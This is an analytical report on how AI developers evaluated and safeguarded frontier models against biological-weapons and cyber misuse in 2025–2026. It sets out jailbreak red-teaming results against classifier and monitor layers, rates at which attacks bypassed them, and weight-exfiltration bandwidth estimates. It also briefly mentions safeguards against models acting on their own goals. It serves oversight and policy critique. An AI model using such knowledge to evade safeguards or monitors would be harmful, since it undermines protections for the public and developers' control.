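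OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this because it considered the test a unique source of evidence. ProtocolQA was also one of the tests on which gpt-oss fell short, so dropping it would have weakened the case for release.

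OpenAI's second argument was that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. At first it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's benchmarks. OpenAI then found that two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were competitive with its fine-tuned version. Their release reduced the risk that gpt-oss would add, although it did not make gpt-oss itself safer. OpenAI had not fine-tuned its competitors' models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities, which strengthens its argument.

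Many small steps could add up to a dangerous one, as with Anthropic's case for Sonnet 4, but here every developer can take a step in turn. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended considering absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July that xAI had not answered questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

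xAI published the results in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. With safeguards removed, the developer version of Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the consumer version scored 71%. The expert average on the test is 22.1%. On BioLP-Bench, which involves finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the two versions scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4% for experts. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking scored 46% on the text part of the virology test that month, though the companies may have set it up differently. On these figures, the case for precautions was at least as strong for Grok 4 as for the models to which other developers applied them.

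xAI called the model's biology abilities "expert-level" and reported filters against help with biological and chemical weapons on all its products. It rated the overall risk as low. Unlike the other three companies, it did not say whether Grok 4 had reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold.

xAI did set a criterion for how well its safeguards must work. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, the framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". A developer can apply such a rule without first settling how dangerous the model is. But a 5% answer rate offers little protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one answer. The post also objected that xAI did not say whether Grok 4 met the criterion. In the model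 card, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a broad set of harmful requests, even when testers tried to trick it, but xAI did not say whether these were the restricted queries in its framework.

xAI gave no date for switching on the filters. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a tester who had tried the model on 10 and 11 July added on 15 July that simple filters now blocked some chemical and biological queries. If that is right, the public had Grok 4 for several days without them. It is one person's observation, and xAI may have had less visible protections running earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had their safeguards in place at launch, which was a large part of what made their decisions precautionary.

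xAI has since published more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers CBRN and cyber capabilities under a new framework. Other organisations have also adopted warning lines. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk across seven areas. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among the twelve companies on METR's list with published safety policies, so they could face the same kind of ambiguous result.

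### Cyber capability at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI placed every model they had tested "meaningfully below" the High level in cybersecurity. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete any of five simulated attacks on a network. Training gpt-oss on hacking challenges hardly helped, because the model mostly failed for reasons not specific to hacking, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

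This evidence supported the August verdict but was a poor guide to how long the verdict would last. When every model scores zero, the scores do not show which one is getting closer to succeeding. Developers also work to fix general failings for ordinary commercial reasons, so a model improved for programming could become better at hacking without any special training.

Late in 2025, OpenAI began warning that its coming models might reach the High capability level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High. As with ChatGPT agent, it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

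The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards its framework required at that level. These safeguards protect against the model acting against its developers' intentions, rather than against people misusing it. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

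OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but it makes a precautionary activation less meaningful. The label is useful to outsiders because it commits a company to a known set of safeguards. If the company can later decide that some of them apply only if the model has a further ability, outsiders have to check each safeguard separately. OpenAI's reply also replaced an uncertain judgement about hacking with another about autonomy.

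OpenAI continued to test for both risks, commissioning targeted red-teaming in advanced cybersecurity and biology for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). The company described the model's safeguards as its strongest so far.

Google had a formal cyber threshold with an alert below it, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic explained in its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe on the scale its policy covers. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all of Anthropic's current cyber tests, including about 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Anthropic also saw signs of abilities it had not expected so soon. It promised harder tests and more monitoring, but the result could not trigger any required safeguards because a rule for uncertain cases can apply only where a threshold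 exists.

### Anthropic's next weapons threshold

Anthropic released both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, and for each it had to decide whether the model needed more. Two higher thresholds mattered. CBRN-4 is the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, which Anthropic had added to its policy in March 2025. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic concluded that neither model had reached either threshold, but wrote that ruling them out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The main results were:

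| Evidence | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology protocol trial, average critical failures out of 18 | Concern below 4.5, later changed to below 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Computational biology tasks | Rule-out requires a score below the line on each task | Over the line on 3 of 6 | Over the line on 6 of 6 |
| AI research tasks | Below 0.6 rules out | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up a piece of code | 300 times, equal to about 40 hours of expert work | 252 times | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental set-up |
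| Staff who thought the model could replace a junior researcher | Under half for Opus 4.5, none set for Opus 4.6 | 0 of 18 | 5 of 16 at first, 0 after follow-up |

In the virology trial, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Before the Opus 4.5 round, Anthropic registered that a score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing ability. People using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, just short of the first threshold.

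For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 and did not mention the threshold for relative scores. The change did not affect the outcome, because 6.6 failures exceeds both thresholds. Anthropic had said in November that its thresholds were very conservative and might change, and a rough calculation shows why. If each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others, a group averaging 4.5 failures would produce a flawless protocol about 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸), while a group averaging 1.8 would do so about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸).

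Crossing the new threshold is therefore stronger evidence that people could succeed, but it gives less early warning. Anthropic had moved the threshold closer to the dangerous level of capability, so the next model can improve more before it triggers any concern. Anthropic could have avoided this trade-off by keeping both thresholds, the old one as an alert and the new one as evidence of danger.

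Anthropic relied mostly on trials and expert judgement for Opus 4.6 because its automated tests were largely saturated. In a second trial, molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, and those using the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. The graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. More than a dozen experts put questions to the model and found it good at summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but poor at telling strong ideas from weak ones.

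These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4, but weaker grounds for being confident of it. Anthropic acknowledged this, calling the rule-out "less clear" than it would like for both models. Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic has limited access to information about state weapons programmes, so it does not know exactly which abilities such a programme lacks. Better scores or more trials cannot provide that information. The November card was also inconsistent, since Anthropic described current models elsewhere in it as "significantly far away" from the threshold.

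### Automated AI research

By November, the automated tests of AI research ability were no longer useful for ruling out that a model could do a junior researcher's job. The tests consist of short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher has to manage vague projects over weeks, so a model can pass the tests and still be unable to do the job. Anthropic turned to its own staff for evidence on longer projects.

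For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic chose a broader group of 16 and asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher given three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so.

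Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, because several of their other responses seemed inconsistent with those answers. All five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16. Its reason for following up was sound, but following up with only these five could only lower the count, and some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood the question. The original count of five would still have met the standard used for Opus 4.5, which allowed anything under half, so Anthropic could have reported it and reached the same verdict.

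Anthropic published these details itself. It called the case for its verdict "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". As with Opus 4, it took precautions because of this uncertainty. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic committed to publishing a report that met this standard shortly after the launch. In November, it had promised to do this for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to settle borderline cases first.

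Anthropic did not treat the weapons threshold the way it treated the AI research threshold, though it had admitted doubts about ruling out either one. It had some reason to distinguish the two, since the biology protocols people wrote with Opus 4.6 still had many critical failures. But the precautions also differed greatly in how much work they required. AI research called for a written report, while weapons called for a new level of safeguards. OpenAI faced a similar difference in August 2025, when caution meant filters for GPT-5 but probably no release at all for gpt-oss. When results were unclear, both companies took precautions that were easy or ready, and otherwise found the model "below the threshold".

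## Which protections were switched on, and were they adequate?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google planned mainly for the same kind of attacker, someone who would need a model's help many times over weeks or months to make a weapon. Their protections therefore had to stop dangerous answers, find the people who kept asking for them, and prevent anyone from stealing the weights and running the model without filters. The table shows what each company described at launch.

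| Protection | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | OpenAI (ChatGPT agent, larger GPT-5 reasoning models) | Google (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time filters | Classifiers on inputs and outputs, at first for biological weapons only | A fast topic classifier, then a reasoning monitor, on messages, tool calls and answers | Unspecified "interventions" in the model and around it, plus rate limits |
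| Later review of usage | Slower, more powerful classifiers | Automated scans and human review, with biological threat experts | Automated flagging, then human review, with CBRN experts |
| Account enforcement | Enforcement of the usage policy, carried over from ASL-2 | Bans, measures against repeat offenders, reports to police in extreme cases | Limits or bans after human review |
| Exemptions for vetted users | Available to organisations that pass manual checks | Still being built | None described |
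| Security of the weights | More than 100 new controls to meet the ASL-3 Standard | A short general description | "Aligned" with level 2 on a scale by RAND, a research organisation |

### How Anthropic's classifier guards work

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its refusals. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works reliably across many. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues for concentrating on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need dozens of good answers. A jailbreak that worked only once, or that made the model's answers vague or wrong, would therefore be of little use. When Anthropic first wrote the ASL-3 Standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the standard's main aim was to change that.

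The company's defence consists of separate language models, called constitutional classifiers, that read what the user sends and what Claude writes. They block the exchange if it falls within a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic built them in three steps:

1. It wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, ones that might be acceptable but are relevant to weapons, and clearly acceptable ones.
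2. It generated artificial requests and answers of each kind.
3. It trained language models on these examples to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones.

A user who persuades Claude to answer still has to get the answer past the classifiers. These often catch facts that anyone could look up, although they are not meant to catch every one.

Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, although the threshold that prompted them also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was considering extending them to some of these. Starting with biology was sensible, since it had the most worrying test results. But anyone seeking help with another kind of weapon faced mainly the older protections, such as Claude's training to refuse.

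In Anthropic's tests before release, the classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, 72.3% of those from the Virology Capabilities Test, and 64.6% of those from WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had not expected the classifiers to block everything in the two published tests, because their designers left out the most dangerous material. The classifiers also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. They blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks that outsiders had submitted against an early version, compared with 93.1% for an older system. These are good results, but they cover only attacks the company already knew about, and attackers will look for new ones.

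### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI sorted biological content into help with weapons, detailed help with risky dual-use work (research that could serve either medicine or an attack), and general explanation. It trained its models to refuse to help with weapons and never to give detailed, practical help with dual-use work. It then added two monitors, a fast classifier that flags content about biology and a slower reasoning model that classifies the flagged answer into one of the categories and determines whether the user may see it.

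OpenAI published accuracy figures for each layer, and OpenAI added figures for GPT-5 in August:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own training | Hard prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs | Safe answers to 87.9% (ChatGPT agent) and 92.1% (gpt-5-thinking) |
| Model's own training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answers to 96.9% and 95.7% |
| Topic classifier | Material resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of what it flagged was biology |
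| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, labelled by biologists | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous |

The reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous examples in OpenAI's test. It should do better on ordinary traffic, because OpenAI had filled the test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. If ChatGPT agent answers 12.1% of hard prompts unsafely and the monitor misses 16.2% of those answers, about 2% of hard prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reaches the user (0.121 × 0.162). At that rate, a user would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of getting one. But this calculation assumes that the model and the monitor fail independently, and a jailbreak that got past both would succeed much more often.

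OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 without repeating the accuracy tests, although a new model may phrase dangerous answers in ways that the old test set does not contain. Outside testers did attack the combined system, which partly makes up for the missing tests.

GPT-5 also brought a new problem because OpenAI offered it to developers who build their own products on it. When a developer's customer asks dangerous questions, OpenAI may see only the developer's account. It therefore introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer, and reserved the right to cut off developers who, after repeated harmful requests, would not use it. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no record of the model's output. OpenAI still screens that output as the model produces it, but has fewer records to review if it later discovers a new kind of attack.

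### Google's mitigations and safety case

Google's specialists and outside partners identified the difficult attack steps that a person with few resources would most need help with. Google then added protections in and around the model to block help with those steps, and tested them against universal jailbreaks and ones aimed at a single question. Google DeepMind argued that building a weapon would take many interactions, each giving the company another chance to detect the attempt.

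Before the launch, Google DeepMind's council reviewed an internal safety case based on these protections and the test results. This went further than a promise to monitor the model because it required someone to explain why the protections were enough. But Google did not publish the safety case or report how much dangerous content its filters caught, how many weaknesses its testers found, or how long the testers took to find them. Outsiders can compare the types of protection with those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not how well they work.

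### Reviewing usage and banning accounts

Real-time filters have to run quickly and use little compute. A later review can use slower, more powerful models, but it cannot stop an answer the user has already received. Anthropic uses such reviews to measure how often the filters fail and to find jailbreaks it can train them to block. Google uses them in a similar way, and human review there can lead to a user's account being limited or disabled.

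OpenAI relied on bans more explicitly. It tested its enforcement system on two days of traffic from people trying to break ChatGPT agent's safeguards. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, but the testers' efforts were intense and obvious, and an attacker who asked a few careful questions a week would be harder to spot.

In *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would work at all, because he expected people to use several accounts. OpenAI had measures against this but published no test of them. Even so, bans make repeated attempts harder, which matters when each attempt has a small chance of success.

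Exemptions help legitimate biologists but also create another route to misuse. Anthropic lets organisations use the model without some of the classifiers after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It pays outside firms to search black markets for these organisations' stolen login credentials, and it can switch the classifiers back on. Under OpenAI's planned scheme, vetted customers would get detailed answers about dual-use work, but the monitors would still block help with weapons.

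### What outside testers found

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early access to test its safeguards. It also hired specialists and opened GPT-5 to testers on a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic ran public challenges and paid bounties. The main published findings were:

| System | Testers and effort | Weaknesses found | Were they fixed? |
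|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Anthropic classifiers, for chemical weapons | Public challenge; successful testers needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average | Of 339 people who got past the first question, 4 got through all eight | Anthropic deployed different classifiers |
| Anthropic's classifiers shortly before release | Bug bounty and other testing; hours not given | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks | Anthropic had effective fixes for all of them |
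| ChatGPT agent | UK AI Security Institute, four rounds | 7 universal attacks | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent | 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds | OpenAI fixed them or judged the content acceptable |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI, a research organisation, 40 hours | 3 partial weaknesses; none defeated every layer | Not stated |
| GPT-5 through the developer interface | 19 people with biology PhDs, about 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful information | OpenAI reported that its monitor would have blocked all 3 |
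| GPT-5 through the developer interface | FAR.AI, 80 hours | Several partial weaknesses, and a possible complete bypass that made answers much worse | OpenAI was working on some of them |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan's platform, 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports | In a sample of 60, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other 2 were grading errors |
| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute; hours not given | Several ways past the model's refusals, one of which passed every layer | A fix was under way when OpenAI published |

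OpenAI did not report separate findings from CAISI's tests of either model's safeguards. OpenAI is the source for all the results on its models, including those from the UK institute.

The UK institute succeeded with help from OpenAI, which gave it information that the public does not have, such as the monitors' written reasoning and the text of the content policy. This made weaknesses easier to find. OpenAI also argued that anyone developing the GPT-5 jailbreak in real life would have triggered many warnings and eventually been banned. But the institute had limited time, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 knowing of an attack that defeated every layer. Stein-Perlman raised a more general problem with the tests of ChatGPT agent, which was that after OpenAI fixed the weaknesses testers had found, nobody outside the company knew how hard it would be to find the next one.

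Anthropic's best evidence on how much effort a jailbreak takes comes from a system it did not deploy. The 50-hour average is from its public challenge on chemical weapons. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. For Opus 4, Anthropic used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms, and it warned that this might make the deployed system less robust.

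Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse. Averaged over the eight chemical questions, successful answers scored 4.8 for detail, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. But the testers moved to the next question as soon as they reached the passing score, so they had no reason to seek more detail. On one question, their answers scored higher than those from the model without safeguards. The challenge is much better evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find than that they would be useless.

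### How much failure the safeguards allow for

Anthropic, like OpenAI, expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to fix them quickly. Anthropic offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled tester about $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. It also paid firms to watch public forums and black markets.

In an experiment, Anthropic had language models write many variations on known attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing another hour or two, but deploying a new classifier could take days. Anthropic expected to complete many fixes within 1 to 10 days, but an attack that exposed a basic flaw might take weeks or months to fix.

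Anthropic estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could mean 6 to 12 days of access over a 60-day weapons project. An attacker could ask dozens of questions in one of those days, so keeping the periods of access short protects people only if the attacker needs to keep coming back for advice. After consulting experts, Anthropic thought it highly likely that such attackers account for most of the risk. But it admitted that a novice might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help, and that it was less sure of its protections in that case.

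This estimate depends on how Anthropic interpreted its own standard. It took "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected a stricter reading that would require it to protect every route or have safeguards that work every time. No company could meet the strictest version, so some tolerance for failure is reasonable. But Anthropic put no number on "significant," so the company itself judges whether it has done enough. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk has the same weakness.

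### Protecting the weights

Filters don't work against someone who has stolen the weights, so Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. Any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. This access is temporary. Company computers run only approved software, changes to sensitive code need extra review, and decoys help reveal intruders.

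Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, a control it considered more experimental than the rest. Because the weights are very large, a low limit makes them slow to steal. If they took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in under two minutes at 10 gigabytes a second, but would need about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and nearly 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. That delay gives security staff time to notice and block the transfer. The limits were preliminary at launch. Anthropic expected that they would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet low enough.

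OpenAI listed access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but gave almost no detail. Stein-Perlman called this "one vacuous paragraph". He thought that OpenAI probably believed it met its own security standard for High capability but had not clearly said so, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove such a claim. He was right that the public account was too thin to assess. Three weeks later, OpenAI used nearly the same paragraph for GPT-5. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, but OpenAI would not have helped a thief by saying whether it met the standard.

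Google's framework required level 2 of RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights once a model reached the CBRN threshold. Google DeepMind reported that its security was already "aligned" with that level, so it needed no new security measures for Deep Think. But this requirement was weaker than Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard. Level 2 is meant to stop professional attackers who take easy opportunities, which makes it more like Anthropic's ASL-2 Standard. Protection against insiders is a main goal of RAND's level 3.

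### Were Anthropic's protections ready?

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for access controls, real-time classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring and rapid fixes, and it had some form of each in place by May 2025. Its security work was less complete. Its limits on outgoing data were preliminary, and it still had to remove exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, just inside the 5 to 10% it had expected the standard to require. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls, and the standard required plans for further audits but not their completion.

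Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 Security Standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the standard's scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. It called the change a "minor revision".

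The timing mattered because, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place. Critics suspected that its security met the new standard but not the old one. They may be right, but Anthropic could also have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, and nothing it has published shows which is true.

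Anthropic defended the change by arguing that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs making weapons. A novice is indeed unlikely to get the weights from a rogue researcher, but criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, and a thief with other motives could pass the weights on. Anthropic itself had warned that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that worried it most. The change may not have weakened the actual controls, since the rule requiring a second person's approval also applied to these employees, but it reduced what Anthropic had to show before it could say it met the standard.

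A dispute six months later showed how much could depend on the new wording. Habryka pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, but in his view a team at one of these companies could extract Claude's weights with a senior executive's support. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year.

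Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee also considered this threat outside the policy's scope. Their answer holds only if "insiders" can include people at other companies, and Habryka objected that hardly anyone reading the policy would read the word that way. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but agreed to argue for clearer wording. Habryka complained that the hosting arrangements did not match what Anthropic had promised, though he did not think they were especially reckless. The unclear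 definition supports his complaint.

### The promise to define ASL-4

When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, critics also objected that it had not yet defined ASL-4. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to do so "by the time we reach ASL-3".

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since October 2024, the levels had referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define future sets in advance. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had tested Opus 4 against them before release. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level, and the 2025 policy did not specify them.

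Anthropic therefore kept the part of the promise it most needed for Opus 4 and revised its policy to drop the rest. A document comparing the old and new policies discussed the change, but the summary on the company's main policy page did not mention it.

### What the protections cost

The most visible drawback is that filters block harmless work. OpenAI chose to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted more false alarms. About a third of what its reasoning monitor flagged in testing was harmless, and the share could be much higher in real use, where dangerous requests are rare. If one biology conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a monitor that caught 84% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would flag about 120 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it caught. Testers of ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious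 about safe biology, and OpenAI thought refusing harmless questions was a more likely problem than giving away dangerous information.

Anthropic found that quick fixes can increase false alarms. After an experiment in rapid retraining, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that were blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce these errors. The test set was difficult, and the company expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of real traffic. It did not publish a false-alarm rate for real traffic at launch.

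Deep Think scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while staying safe, and Google DeepMind attributed such drops to refusals of harmless requests. The test covers safety in general, so the drop does not measure the effect of the CBRN protections alone.

Classifiers also need computing power, because another model has to read every exchange. Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" in May 2025 and gave no figure. For Opus 4 it used smaller classifiers, which run faster and need less computing power but may be easier to defeat. A later Anthropic risk report still lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty among the protections for its ASL-3 models, so these burdens have continued.

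## Did later study show whether the thresholds had been crossed?

Later study did not show that Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed its developer's threshold for biological weapons. Google eventually concluded that Deep Think had not. Anthropic and OpenAI moved on to stronger models and kept their protections, but did not announce firmer conclusions about the old ones. The best outside evidence comes from a laboratory trial in which novices got little measurable help from the AI models of mid-2025. But so few participants, with or without AI, finished the work that the trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the odds of success.

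### What the written tests left open

In June 2025, three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers. The most common kind was the benchmark, a set of questions marked automatically, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models had scored mostly below human experts on the public benchmarks, but by 2025 they scored clearly above the experts on most of these benchmarks.

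It was hard to tell what those high scores meant. ProtocolQA, for example, tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought that many questions in WMDP resembled a science quiz. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it covers practical knowledge that people rarely write down, but they still doubted that a good score on multiple-choice questions meant a model could really help an amateur.

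For most of the other tests, outsiders had to rely on the developer's account. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but developers also left out harmless facts, such as how hard the testers had tried to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, while Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published anything on the subject. Although o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, nobody could say how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

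None of the tests addressed sceptics' two main objections. One is that making a weapon takes manual skill, which people learn by doing. The other is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg gave both objections some weight, but noted that expert virologists do not consider manual skill a bigger obstacle than others, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

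They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They nevertheless found Anthropic "largely justified" in activating its protections. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out the danger. The tests were too weak to rule it out, and their results made it plausible. Their finding supports Anthropic's account of its own uncertainty but is much weaker evidence about Opus 4 itself, because a developer with even poorer tests could have truthfully made the same claim.

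Ho and Berg thought only trials in a real laboratory were likely to answer the sceptics, but they expected even those to be partly misleading. Supplying the laboratory would make the work look easier than it is, while limiting the trial to a few weeks would make it look harder. Both warnings apply to the trial that began two weeks later.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from a biological field. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use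 only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no technical instruction. Staff gave them goals but no methods, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included useless items. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code.

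The group with AI could switch freely among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what novices could get from the models themselves, whereas OpenAI had given novices in its own trial a product with the safeguards on.

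| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, people who met the attendance requirement | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| All three core tasks, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
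| A typical task of this kind, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

People with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, but only nine people succeeded in total. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the direction of the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

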